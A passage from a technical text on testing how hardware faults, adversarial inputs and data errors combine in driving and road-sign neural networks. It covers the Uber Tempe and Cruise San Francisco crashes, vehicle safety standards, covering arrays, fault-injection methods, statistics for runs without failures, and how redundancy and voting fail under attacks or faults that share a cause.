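DriveFI combines a fault with a driving situation but does not combine two kinds of fault, so it gives no value of I for such a pair. Its simulators can produce rain and fog, so repeating the search with camera images degraded by weather would show whether bad weather creates new critical moments or makes the existing ones more dangerous.

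### Errors that never reach the road

Of the 2,400 random bit flips in DriveAV's graphics processor, 1.9% changed a driving command, and none of these changes endangered the car. Jha and colleagues give several reasons. The software recalculates its commands many times a second, so a correct command soon replaces a wrong one. Sensor fusion combines data from the cameras and lidar, a laser scanner, and can compensate for an error in one of them. Tracking keeps an object in the software's model of the road when the software fails to detect it in a single frame, and a controller smooths out sudden changes in throttle and steering.

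Another 7.35% of the flips made the software crash or hang. The researchers expected a backup system to handle these cases and did not count them as hazards. The reassuring result therefore depends on a backup that the experiment did not test.

Masking also becomes less reliable the longer an error lasts. In one run, the throttle was wrong for 30 consecutive frames, or about four seconds, and DriveAV compensated by braking. In a similar run, Apollo did not have time to stop, and the fault led to a hazard.

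The design of the system matters too. In 43% of simulations, corrupting Apollo's lane classification brought the car closer to an obstacle, or further from the centre of its lane, than in any fault-free run. DriveAV did not have this weakness. Jha and colleagues attribute this partly to an additional neural network that detects drivable space whether or not the software has identified the objects around the car. However, the two systems drove in different scenarios, so this was not a controlled comparison.

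The same mechanisms should make some adversarial inputs harmless. If an altered picture fools the camera for one frame, lidar and tracking may still locate the obstacle, and the car brakes as usual. This is an inference, because DriveFI injected faults and did not test attacks. DriveFI's search selected no faults in the camera's own classification of an object, but 15% of the critical faults corrupted the classification after sensor fusion. This suggests that an attacker who fools only the camera may achieve nothing, while one who fools the fused result just as a pedestrian appears might need only a single frame.

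An attack can also last longer than a transient fault. A printed pattern may stay in view for several seconds, longer than the tracker keeps an object after detections stop. A hardware fault could help the attacker by disabling the lidar that would have corrected the camera. Testing the camera's classifier alone would miss both problems and exaggerate the danger of attacks that the rest of the system corrects.

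### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system and a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own records:

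| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, but not on the car's path |
| 1.5 | "Other" again, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency but suppresses braking for one second |
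| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

The Uber vehicle's sensors detected the pedestrian in time. However, whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It often predicted that she would stay where she was. The software was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators encountered them routinely and its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times.

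Uber had introduced the one-second delay to avoid violent braking after false alarms, and relied on the operator to act in an emergency. She was looking down for five of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was off because its radar could interfere with Uber's and the brakes had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems.

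As far as the investigation shows, the crash involved no hardware fault, adversarial input or data error in the narrow sense. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure. A silent hardware fault would also have gone unreported, but the software's design is enough to explain the system's behavior. The NTSB describes no attack and attributes the wrong predictions to design choices, not to bad training data. In the terms used by Avižienis and colleagues, the changing labels were errors and the design choices were faults. The NTSB names the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and lists Uber's poor risk management among the contributing factors.

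The best-supported single change is to leave the Volvo's emergency braking on. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and the braking avoided a collision in 17 of them, often because a slower car gave her time to get out of its way. In the other three, the impact speed was below 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and those impact speeds may be too low because, according to the NTSB, the system could slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian, so a car travelling at 43 mph would still be moving at 15 mph. However, a British research centre repeated the situation on a test track with a dummy, and the same model of Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

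Removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved much less. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the software recognised the emergency. The software also limited the increase in braking to 5 m/s² per second. By a rough calculation, a car braking within this limit would still have reached her at more than 30 mph, or at about 23 mph under the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted later. Uber's revised software avoided the crash in the company's simulation, but Uber had changed several things at once, including how the software tracked pedestrians and predicted their movements, so the result does not show which change was sufficient.

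### San Francisco, October 2023

The second accident involved a real data error. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the accident in a report that Cruise commissioned and released with parts blacked out (Cruise, 2024).

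The chain that led to the dragging was as follows:

1. The car's body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar just before impact, and only her raised leg remained in view.
2. The software used this incomplete record to locate the impact, and wrongly concluded that something had hit the side of the car.
3. For a side impact, the software pulls over to the outermost lane. For a frontal impact, it makes an emergency stop.
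4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane. The software therefore rejected the place where the car had stopped.
5. The car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph. A side camera recorded the pedestrian's feet and lower legs, but the software did not classify or track them.
6. One rear wheel turned at a different speed from the others, and the software stopped the car.

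In the last step, one mistake limited the harm from another. The car's diagnostics indicated a failed wheel-speed sensor, according to a passage quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging a Pedestrian Was a Big Enough Deal to Fix the Cars*. The sensor was working, and the wheel was spinning on the pedestrian's leg. Without this false diagnosis, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), an independent analysis of the same reports.

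Exponent reviewed the car's maintenance orders and found no hardware or software fault that had contributed to the accident. The car had issued a request for camera recalibration that morning, but tests before noon confirmed that the problem was fixed. Maintenance records can't rule out a silent fault, though the accident can be explained without one. The accident did not involve an attack on the software. The faults Exponent did find were the wrong map label, which is a data error, and a weakness in how the software located impacts.

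These two faults form a four-cell case:

| | Correct lane edge in the map | Wrong lane edge in the map |
|---|---|---|
| Impact judged to be frontal | Car stays where it is | Car stays where it is |
| Impact judged to be from the side | Car stays where it is | Car pulls over and drags the pedestrian |

If dragging counts as one unit of harm, I = 1. Neither fault alone would have caused the dragging, so correcting either one would have prevented it. The table is deduced from Exponent's explanation, on the assumption that the software had no other reason to reject the stopping place. Nobody repeated the accident under all four conditions.

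The more dependable fix is to change how the car behaves after an impact, since Koopman points out that mapping errors are inevitable. He argues that the car should have waited for permission from Cruise's remote staff, who connected within about five seconds but found it already moving. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023 and claimed to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, that the updated version would have kept the car stationary.

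It is less clear whether the taxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent's summary concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman cites another page of the same report to argue that braking as soon as the pedestrian entered the taxi's lane would have prevented contact. At that moment, she was 21.5 feet ahead and the taxi was travelling at 18.4 mph. If it had braked as hard as the Tempe car could, at about 0.9 g, it would have needed some 13 feet to stop. That leaves a third of a second for the system to react, which is possible but tight. Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology centre at Stanford University, notes that the analysis is heavily redacted, which prevents outsiders from checking the details, and that it comes from a firm known for working with defendants.

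The situation was already dangerous before the Nissan hit the pedestrian. Almost five seconds before the taxi hit her, its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility of one, and the taxi kept accelerating.

### What the vehicle standards cover

Different international standards cover different causes. "Required" below means required of a company that follows the standard, not necessarily by law. In 2019, the NTSB noted that NHTSA had set no mandatory safety standards for automated driving systems.

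ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a processor that sends the wrong throttle command. It requires engineers to consider each malfunction in the driving situations where it could cause harm, and to rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation occurs and whether the people involved could prevent it. The standard therefore covers the combination that DriveFI searches for, a fault that occurs in a driving situation that makes it dangerous. It also covers some pairs of hardware faults, such as when a protective circuit fails unnoticed and the part it protects then fails.

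ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but not well enough for the situation. The Tempe software's failure to expect a pedestrian away from a crosswalk is an example. Koopman draws the same lesson from the San Francisco case, where the car was unsafe even though no hardware or software failure was identified. Under the standard, engineers look for the conditions that expose such weaknesses. A wrong map label could be one of them, but the team has to think to test it together with a misjudged impact.

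Engineers following the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 identify possible attacks, estimate how feasible each one is and assess the harm, including harm to people. The standard largely leaves it to them whether to consider attacks on a car with a faulty sensor.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI components in road vehicles. It covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, so it combines the topics of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the same neural network. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs.

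| Combined case | Position under the standards |
|---|---|
| Hardware fault in a dangerous driving situation | Required by ISO 26262 |
| Hardware fault and an unnoticed fault in its protection | Required by ISO 26262 |
| Inadequate performance in a difficult situation | Required by ISO 21448 |
| Hardware fault and inadequate performance of a neural network | Both within ISO/PAS 8800, but a joint test depends on the team |
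| Hardware fault and an attack | Possible under ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 together, but easily missed |

A lidar failure during an adversarial attack on the camera is easy to miss in testing because separate teams usually work on the two problems. ISO 26262 requires a company to maintain communication between its safety and cybersecurity specialists, but they can exchange reports without ever running a joint test. The car could then pass each team's tests and still hit a pedestrian when both problems occur at once.

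## Designing and running a combined-fault test

A tester running a combined-fault test has to choose which faults to combine, decide how and in what order to apply them, and work out what conclusions the results can support. For example, a hypothetical road-sign classifier runs on an edge device in each of 10,000 delivery vans. An edge device here is a small computer that runs the model where the pictures are taken instead of sending them to a data centre. Each van classifies 100,000 pictures a day, so the fleet classifies a billion.

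### Estimating how often faults coincide

The tester first lists the faults that the vans could meet, preferably drawing on incident reports. Yu and colleagues reviewed 160 papers and code repositories and found discrepancies between the faults that injection tools simulate and the failures that occur in practice. A list copied from a tool's menu may therefore omit faults that occur on the road.

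Suppose that a transient hardware fault corrupts one classification in a million (10⁻⁶), and that someone has altered one picture in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) to deceive the classifier. If the two are independent, the expected number of coincidences a day is:

10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁴ = 0.1

That is one every ten days. If one van in 1,000 has a permanent fault instead, the rate is 10⁹ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 100 a day.

How long a fault lasts can matter more than how often it occurs. A flipped bit in the stored weights may be as rare as any other transient fault, but it lasts until the model is reloaded. If each van reloads its model once a day and the flip can happen at any time, the wrong weight affects 50,000 pictures on average. Wrong training labels affect every picture because all the vans run the same trained network.

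| Fault | Pictures exposed per day | Exposed pictures that are also under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Transient fault in one calculation | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Permanent fault on one van in 1,000 | 1 million | 100 |
| Flipped weight that lasts until the daily reload | 50 million | 5,000 |
| Wrong labels in the shared training data | 1 billion | 100,000 |

The figure for the permanent fault is an upper limit, because a defective chip can be right nearly all the time, as Google's were. If the defect corrupts only one picture in 1,000, coincidences fall from 100 a day to 0.1. Most coincidences will also do no harm. To estimate how many wrong answers the separate tests would fail to predict, the tester multiplies the number of coincidences by the interaction I. With 100 coincidences a day, an I of 5 percentage points would mean five such answers a day.

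All these products assume that the problems are independent, which they may not be if they share a cause such as heat. Suppose that, averaged over a year, arithmetic faults affect one picture in a million and camera noise affects one in 10,000. Multiplying these averages gives 0.1 coincidences a day. But if both problems occur only on the hottest 1% of days, each is 100 times as frequent on those days, and the fleet has 1,000 coincidences on every hot day. Over the year, that averages ten a day, or 100 times the first estimate. The tester should therefore estimate the rates separately for hot and cool days before multiplying them.

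An attacker who chooses the timing makes the two events even less independent. The fleet receives 100,000 altered pictures a day. If the attacker finds out which ten vans have the permanent fault and sends every altered picture to them, the number of coincidences rises from 100 to 100,000. If the attacker can also cause the fault, as with Rowhammer, the rate of accidental bit flips no longer matters, and the tester has to estimate how much access and effort the attack requires. A tiny product of two rates is a good reason to drop a pair of events from the list only if nobody could cause the pair on purpose.

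### Covering many combinations with few tests

Suppose the list has ten factors: weight faults, arithmetic faults, dead camera pixels, attack strength, wrong training labels, corrupted camera settings, image noise, light, temperature and number format. With three levels each, such as none, mild and severe, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. At ten minutes per combination, testing them all would take more than a year.

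A covering array is a much smaller set of tests in which every pair of levels, for any two factors, occurs at least once. Four of the factors have 81 combinations, but nine tests cover all their pairs:

| Test | Weight fault | Attack | Wrong labels | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | 0% | Day |
| 2 | None | Weak | 2% | Dusk |
| 3 | None | Strong | 10% | Glare |
| 4 | One flip | None | 2% | Glare |
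| 5 | One flip | Weak | 10% | Day |
| 6 | One flip | Strong | 0% | Dusk |
| 7 | Stuck at zero | None | 10% | Dusk |
| 8 | Stuck at zero | Weak | 0% | Glare |
| 9 | Stuck at zero | Strong | 2% | Day |

Any two columns together contain all nine pairs of levels. Each row is one configuration, and the tester runs the full set of labelled test images under it.

The saving grows with the number of factors. A table in *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) shows that ten three-level factors need at least 14 tests to cover every pair, while any number of factors from 11 to 20 needs only 15. Covering every triple takes more tests. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example with ten four-level factors, in which 151 tests cover every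 triple. Covering them with randomly chosen tests would take more than 900. NIST's free ACTS software generates arrays that cover combinations of any size from two factors to six.

#### From a failing row to an interaction

A covering array can reveal a failure without showing which faults caused it. Suppose accuracy collapses in test 5, which combines a flipped bit, a weak attack and 10% wrong labels. The cause could be any one of these faults, any two, or all three. No other test in the table has the same labels and the same light, so the array doesn't contain the four cells needed to calculate I. The tester then has to hold the labels and light constant and run a four-cell test of the flip and the attack. Repeating this with 0% wrong labels shows whether the labels matter too.

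For compound failures, 27 tests may be better than 14. They can include every combination of weight fault, attack strength and wrong labels while still covering each pair of levels from any two of the ten factors three times. To build such a set, the tester numbers each factor's levels 0, 1 and 2 and runs the three main factors through all 27 combinations. Each of the other seven factors follows its own rule, such as adding the levels of two main factors and taking the remainder after dividing by 3. The "wrong labels" column in the nine-test table follows that rule.

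Some combinations are impossible, such as an attack prepared on the faulty network paired with the level "no fault". The tester should exclude these before generating the array, because a row that nobody can run would leave all its other pairs untested.

#### Do failures involve only a few factors?

Covering pairs or triples is enough only if failures rarely depend on more factors than that. Evidence suggests this is true of ordinary software. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. It counted how many conditions had to hold at once for each failure to occur, and found that none needed more than six. In the NASA system, a single condition triggered 67% of failures,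 one or two conditions accounted for 93%, and up to three for 98%.

However, testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more, according to the NIST guide. Tests of all pairs in planning software for a NASA spacecraft found over 80% of two types of flaw but only about half of the bugs in the program's engine and interface.

The data are also incomplete, since only 109 of 342 medical device recall reports contained enough detail to count the conditions. Failures with many conditions may be harder to describe, in which case they would be more common among the other 233. Kuhn's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, an early summary of six studies, called the evidence "certainly not conclusive". NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* still cautions that covering all combinations of four to six factors does not guarantee finding every defect.

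None of those six studies examined neural networks, and the pattern may not carry over to them. A bug in ordinary code often appears only when a few explicit conditions are met. In the NIST guide's example, a faulty line runs only if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300. A neural network instead adds up many small effects. Suppose a network classifies a stop sign correctly with a margin of 0.6, and each of ten disturbances reduces that margin by 0.07. Any eight of them leave a margin of 0.04, and the answer is still right. A ninth reduces it to −0.03, so this failure depends on nine factors, far more than any failure in the software studies.

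Adding one test with every factor at its most harmful level is a precaution that takes little extra work. This test would catch the nine-factor failure, but it could miss others because some faults partly cancel each other out, as a stuck weight and an attack can.

Existing uses of covering arrays in machine learning do little to settle the doubt. Many treat features of the data as the factors. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) uses the dimensions of the model's inputs and outputs, so coverage describes how varied a dataset is, not which faults the tester has combined. *TestifAI* (2026) describes earlier work that combined pairs of real-world disturbances, but notes that such methods aim at diversity and coverage and do not model how interactions affect the network's behaviour. Pairwise coverage can help find problems, but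 a tester should not treat it as evidence that none remain until someone counts how many factors were behind each failure in a large sample of neural-network failures.

Choosing the levels is another source of error. Attack strength is continuous, so the tester has to pick a few values to represent the range, and these can miss an interaction as erratic as the JV3 multiplier's.

### Injecting the faults

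A tester can introduce a hardware fault at several points between the physical chip and the network's weights. *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) compares methods that simulate or emulate faults. The table also includes tests on real hardware, such as those Ma and colleagues ran on defective machines.

| Method | What the tester does | Realism | Cost |
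|---|---|---|---|
| Real hardware | Runs the network on defective or deliberately disturbed machines | Real faults, but only those the machines happen to have | Machines are hard to obtain, and faults are hard to control or repeat |
| Circuit simulation | Simulates the chip's logic and changes signals inside it | High, if the simulated circuit matches the chip | Extremely slow for chips of this size |
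| Circuit emulation | Builds the circuit on a reconfigurable chip and injects faults there | Similar to circuit simulation | Much faster, but difficult to adapt to another design |
| Software | Changes weights or signals while the network runs | Includes few details of the hardware | Cheapest and most flexible |

For the vans, software injection is fast enough to screen many combinations, but a single flipped bit may not resemble what a broken circuit produces. As a compromise, the tester can record patterns of wrong results in a circuit simulator and reproduce them in software, as *LLM-PRISM* did for faults during training. The tester can reserve the slowest and most realistic method, repeating the test on a van's actual computer, for the few combinations that looked worst.

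The software copy has to use the same number format as the vans. Huang and colleagues cite one study in which accuracy dropped sharply at one wrong bit in ten million, and another in which it began to fall only above one in 100,000. Both experiments were sound, and the difference came mainly from how each rounded its numbers. A tester who injects faults into a full-precision network when the vans use 8-bit numbers could misjudge the error rate at which accuracy falls by a similar factor.

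Data errors need other tools. Yu and colleagues describe one, the JENGA framework, which measures how missing values, outliers, typing errors and noise affect a model's predictions. Errors in the training labels take longer to test because the tester has to retrain the network at each level of label noise, and repeat this several times to measure the random variation.

Whatever the method, the tester should confirm that each fault took effect, since error correction or a reload may have removed it first. If the log records only that the tester requested a bit flip, the network will appear to have tolerated faults that were removed. The log should also distinguish faults that never reached the calculation from those that did but left the answer unchanged.

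#### Why nobody can test every fault

Huang and colleagues show how long exhaustive testing can take, using the example of finding the five most fragile layers in a network of 153. There are 654,045,930 ways to choose five layers. Testing each choice on 1,000 pictures, at 50 pictures a second, takes 20 seconds, so testing them all for one kind of fault on clean pictures would take around 420 years. Adding an equal number of attacked pictures would double that, not counting the time needed to prepare the attacks.

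The proposed remedy replaces some of the simulation with statistics. The effects of random bit flips spread over many neurons and add up, so the total disturbance approximately follows a normal distribution. A tester can then estimate the damage from the disturbance inside the network instead of measuring accuracy on every picture. This made simulation almost 100 times faster, but a test that would have taken 420 years would still take more than four. The model assumes that errors are random and independent. An attacker's alteration is neither, so the method needs checking before it is used in a combined test.

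Importance sampling instead reduces the number of faults a test must inject. *ISimDL* (Colucci, Steininger and Shafique, 2023) calculates how strongly each weight, signal and bit influences the network's output, and injects faults into the influential ones more often. In tests on two networks, with photographs of everyday objects and of German traffic signs, the share of injected faults that proved critical was up to 15 times as high as with random choice, and it reached 60% within the first 100 faults. Some earlier tools achieved about 80% by excluding about four-fifths of the possible faults in advance. ISimDL excludes none, so a long enough run can still reach all of them.

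That 60% is not a failure rate, because the method looks for trouble on purpose. To estimate how often a random fault would cause a failure, the tester has to weight the results by how common each group of faults is. Suppose 1% of the bits look influential, and the tester flips 100 of those and 100 of the others. Sixty of the first group and one of the second cause failures:

| Group | Share of all bits | Failures in 100 flips | Contribution to the failure rate |
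|---|---|---|---|
| Influential bits | 1% | 60 | 0.60 percentage points |
| Other bits | 99% | 1 | 0.99 percentage points |

The weighted estimate of the failure rate is 1.59%, although 30.5% of the injected flips caused a failure. More than half of the estimate comes from a single failure in the second group, so the tester should inject more flips in that group before relying on the estimate. The weighting is unnecessary if the test is only meant to find weaknesses.

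A combined test also needs a different way to rank weights by importance. A weight that hardly matters for clean pictures may matter a great deal for altered ones, as in the Rowhammer backdoors, where the trigger activates a neuron that is normally almost inactive. If the tester ranks the weights using clean pictures alone, the search will tend to miss faults that do harm only in combination. Ranking the weights once on clean pictures and once on attacked ones, then sampling from both lists, reduces this risk. DriveFI applied a similar idea to time when it searched for the moments when a fault would endanger a car.

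### Fixing the order of fault and attack

If the tester prepares the attack before injecting the fault, the result applies to an attacker who does not know about the fault. If the tester injects the fault first, it applies to one who has adapted. The two results can point in opposite directions. In this invented example for the vans, the numbers are accuracies in per cent:

| Pictures | Healthy van | Faulty van |
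|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95 | 90 |
| Attack prepared on the healthy network | 70 | 72 |
| Attack prepared on the faulty network | 85 | 55 |

Against the unadapted attack, the fault seems to help, because I is 90 + 70 − 95 − 72 = −7 percentage points. For the adapted attack, the tester can reasonably calculate I in two ways. The first is to give each van the attack prepared on its own network, so I is 90 + 70 − 95 − 55 = 10. This measures how much the fault adds to the damage that a well-prepared attacker can do. The second is to show both vans the pictures prepared on the faulty network, so I is 90 + 85 − 95 − 55 = 25. This measures how much the effect of those pictures depends on the fault. Readers can't interpret a value of I unless the report states which pictures each van received.

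Which order is realistic depends on how long the fault lasts and on what the attacker can reach:

| Situation | Where to prepare the attack |
|---|---|
| Fault that lasts for one calculation | Healthy network, since the attacker cannot predict the fault |
| Flipped weight that lasts until the next reload | Healthy network, and also the faulty one if the attacker can query the van before it reloads |
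| Permanent fault in one van | Healthy network for a printed sign that any van may pass; faulty network for an attacker with access to that van |
| Imprecision that every van shares | The network as it runs on the vans, because the attacker can buy one |
| Memory fault that the attacker causes | Choose the fault and the alteration together |

Both attacks must have the same limits, such as the maximum change to a pixel and the number of steps and queries. The fault must also stay the same while the tester prepares and evaluates an adapted attack. If the software draws a new random fault for each run, the tester prepares the attack on one faulty network and tries it on another, so the test mostly measures how well attacks transfer between faulty networks.

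A programming mistake can also make a fault look protective. Many attacks use the network's gradients to decide how to alter a picture. If the injected fault produces infinite or invalid numbers, the gradients become useless and the attack barely changes the picture. The classifier then appears robust, although a different attack might easily succeed. The tester can check for this by comparing the two attacks on the faulty van. The adapted attack should do at least as much damage, because its designer knows more. If it does less, the attack software has probably failed, and the tester should use a method that needs only the network's answers. Counting a picture as vulnerable if either attack succeeds is also safest.

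Order matters in a second sense when events happen one after another. Suppose a bit flips, an altered picture arrives and the van reloads its weights. These events can happen in six orders, but the flip and the attack can combine only in the two where the picture arrives after the flip with no reload in between. A covering array lists which conditions occur in a test but not when they occur. Kuhn and colleagues warned in 2004 that the method may be less effective for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. The 2010 guide includes a chapter on sequence-covering arrays, which cover orders of events. With only three events, the tester can run all six orders.

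### Analysing the results, including the absence of failures

Before the first run, the tester should write down which baseline to use, how large an interaction would matter and which results would lead to a follow-up. Ten factors form 45 pairs. If no pair interacts and the tester checks each one at the usual 5% significance level, about two will look significant by chance. The tester should therefore retest any promising screening result with a four-cell test that uses new fault patterns and, where training is part of the question, newly trained networks. Including the screening data in the final estimate would exaggerate the interaction, since the tester selected that pair because its interaction looked large.

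Often the tester sees no combined failure at all. This does not mean that the probability of one is zero. If the true probability is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with such a result makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the probability is below about 0.3%. One failure raises the upper limit to roughly 4.7/n.

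This rule also shows how long the test has to be. Suppose the company will accept no more than one combined failure a year from the permanent fault. At 100 coincidences a day, or 36,500 a year, the probability that a coincidence leads to a combined failure must be at most one in 36,500. To show this, the tester needs about 3 × 36,500, or 110,000, independent runs without a combined failure. If the attacker could aim at the faulty vans and raise the number of coincidences to 100,000 a day, the same target would take about 110 million runs, and removing the fault would probably be easier than testing it that many times.

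Such claims most often go wrong by treating runs as independent when they aren't. Suppose the tester injects 50 fault patterns, runs 10,000 attacked pictures on each and sees no failure. With n as the total of 500,000 runs, 3/n gives an upper limit of six in a million. But all 10,000 pictures on one pattern share the same fault. If 4% of fault patterns make the network collapse under attack, a sample of 50 will miss all of them about 13% of the time. For the share of dangerous fault patterns, n is 50 and the upper limit is about 6%, however many pictures are run on each pattern. The same applies to training errors, for which n is the number of trained networks.

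The runs must also be a random sample of the situations the claim covers. The 14 tests of a covering array are not a random sample because the tester chose them to spread over the possible combinations, regardless of how often each one occurs on the road. Passing all 14 therefore gives no upper limit on the failure rate. With importance sampling, the tester applies the rule to each group separately. In the earlier example, if none of the 100 flips among the less influential bits had caused a failure, up to 3% of those bits could still have been dangerous. The less influential bits make up 99% of all bits, so most of the uncertainty in the result would come from this group.

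An average can also hide a dangerous fault pattern. Suppose the permanent fault is harmless in nine of the ten affected vans but makes the tenth fail under every attack. The average failure rate when fault and attack coincide is then 10%, but the tenth van misreads about ten signs a day. The tester should report the worst fault patterns along with the average, and reuse them to test repairs.

### What a reviewer should ask for

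A reviewer who did not run the test can judge much of it from what the report contains. The most useful requests, and the signs that something has gone wrong, are:

| Ask for | Sign of a poor test |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in all four cells, for the same network and set of pictures | The report compares only the undisturbed system with the doubly faulty one |
| The estimated exposure, with the reasons for assuming independence | The report multiplies two rates although an attacker can choose the timing |
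| A list of the combinations covered and left out | "Full coverage" appears without stating whether it means pairs, triples or more |
| The number format and the protections in the deployed system | The tester used a full-precision copy, or switched off error correction that the real device uses |
| Proof that the injected faults reached the calculation | The network seems to tolerate nearly everything, and the log shows only requests to inject |
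| Which network the attacker used, and the limits on each attack | An attack adapted to the fault does less damage than one that ignores it |
| Results at several severities | The fault alone reduces the network to guessing, and the report then presents a negative I as protection |
| Results for each fault pattern and each training run | The margin of error shrinks as the tester adds pictures, although the number of fault patterns stays the same |
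| The weights behind any importance sampling | The report presents the share of critical faults among those selected as a failure rate |
| An upper limit wherever no failure occurred | "No failures" appears without the number of independent runs |

Some of these defects are easy to repair. If the report gives all four accuracies, the reviewer can calculate I under several baselines. If it also gives individual results for each fault pattern, the reviewer can calculate the margin of error for I. The reviewer can add an upper limit with one division. A missing cell is more serious, because the reviewer cannot calculate how the network would have performed under the attack alone. The same is true if the tester never tried an adapted attack. In either case, the reviewer should ask for the missing runs before accepting any claim about whether the faults amplify or cancel each other.

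## Choosing protections that do not undermine one another

Researchers usually test a protection against one kind of fault, but it can make the system more sensitive to another that its designers did not consider. Shafique and colleagues note that every approach has its own limits. Some of the entries below are based on experiments and others on reasoning about how each protection works.

| Protection | Catches | Misses | May worsen |
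|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | A single flipped bit in a block of memory | Several flips in one block, wrong arithmetic, altered inputs, bad training data | Speed and free memory |
| Repeated computation | Passing faults in arithmetic | Permanent faults if the same circuit repeats the work; wrong weights; altered inputs | Speed and energy use |
| Limits on activation values | Faults that produce very large signals | Faults and attacks whose signals look normal | Accuracy on unusual inputs |
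| Training with simulated bit errors | Many random flips and some deliberate ones | Errors of a kind absent from the training | Ordinary accuracy; tolerance of errors elsewhere in the chip |
| Adversarial training | Alterations like those in the training | Other alterations; memory faults | Ordinary accuracy; resistance to some backdoors |
| Input filtering | Isolated wrong pixels and some attacks | Attacks designed to pass the filter; faults that occur after it | Fine detail |
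| Label cleaning | Many wrong labels | Poisoned pictures with correct labels; hardware faults | Accuracy on rare categories |
| Ensemble of models | Mistakes by a minority of the models | Mistakes that the models share | Energy use; accuracy when most of the models are wrong |

### When copies agree on a wrong answer

A common way to tolerate hardware faults is to run three copies of a model and accept any answer that at least two of them give. Suppose each copy fails with probability p = 0.01, independently of the others. The vote fails if two or three copies fail:

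3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0003

Now suppose a tenth of each copy's failures have a common cause, such as a power fault that affects all three. The common cause has a probability of 0.001, which leaves 0.009 for each copy's independent failures. The vote then fails with probability:

0.001 + 3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.0012

| Share of failures with a common cause | Probability that the vote fails | Improvement over one copy |
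|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0003 | 34 times |
| 1% | 0.0004 | 26 times |
| 10% | 0.0012 | 8 times |
| 50% | 0.0051 | 2 times |
| 100% | 0.01 | None |

With a 10% share, the common cause accounts for about four-fifths of the remaining failures. Adding copies can't remove it, so using five copies, of which three must agree, lowers the probability of failure only from 0.0012 to 0.0010.

These figures assume that the wrong copies agree with each other. Two independent hardware faults may produce different wrong labels, so there is no majority and the system can raise an alarm. An adversarial input triggers no such alarm, because all three copies of the model perform the same calculation on the same picture and give the same wrong answer.

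Taking a majority vote among three different models helps only if the attack does not fool most of them. Suppose an attack independently pushes each model to the same wrong label with probability 0.6. The vote is then wrong with probability 0.648, which is worse than a single model. In practice the models' errors are unlikely to be independent, because an input altered to fool one model often fools others trained for the same task.

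Models that learn from the same bad labels also share errors, though not necessarily all of them. In a two-dimensional example in *United We Stand* (2023), three models all fit the same false label, but their majority vote produces a boundary closer to the correct one than any single model's. This can happen if the models go wrong in different places around the false label. For example, if the mislabelled point is at 0, one model might err from −2 to 0.1, another from −0.1 to 2 and the third from −0.1 to 0.1. Two or more of them are wrong only between −0.1 and 0.1, so the vote removes most of the damage but is still wrong at the mislabelled point.

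An ensemble can guard against hardware faults without tripling the computation. *Special Session* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2022), a survey of fault-tolerant deep learning, describes a design that runs several small networks instead of three copies of a large one. A voter compares the networks' scores and corrects most of the wrong answers that transient faults cause. The result covers only hardware faults, so it does not show how the ensemble would respond to altered pictures or shared label errors.

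### Checking memory and arithmetic

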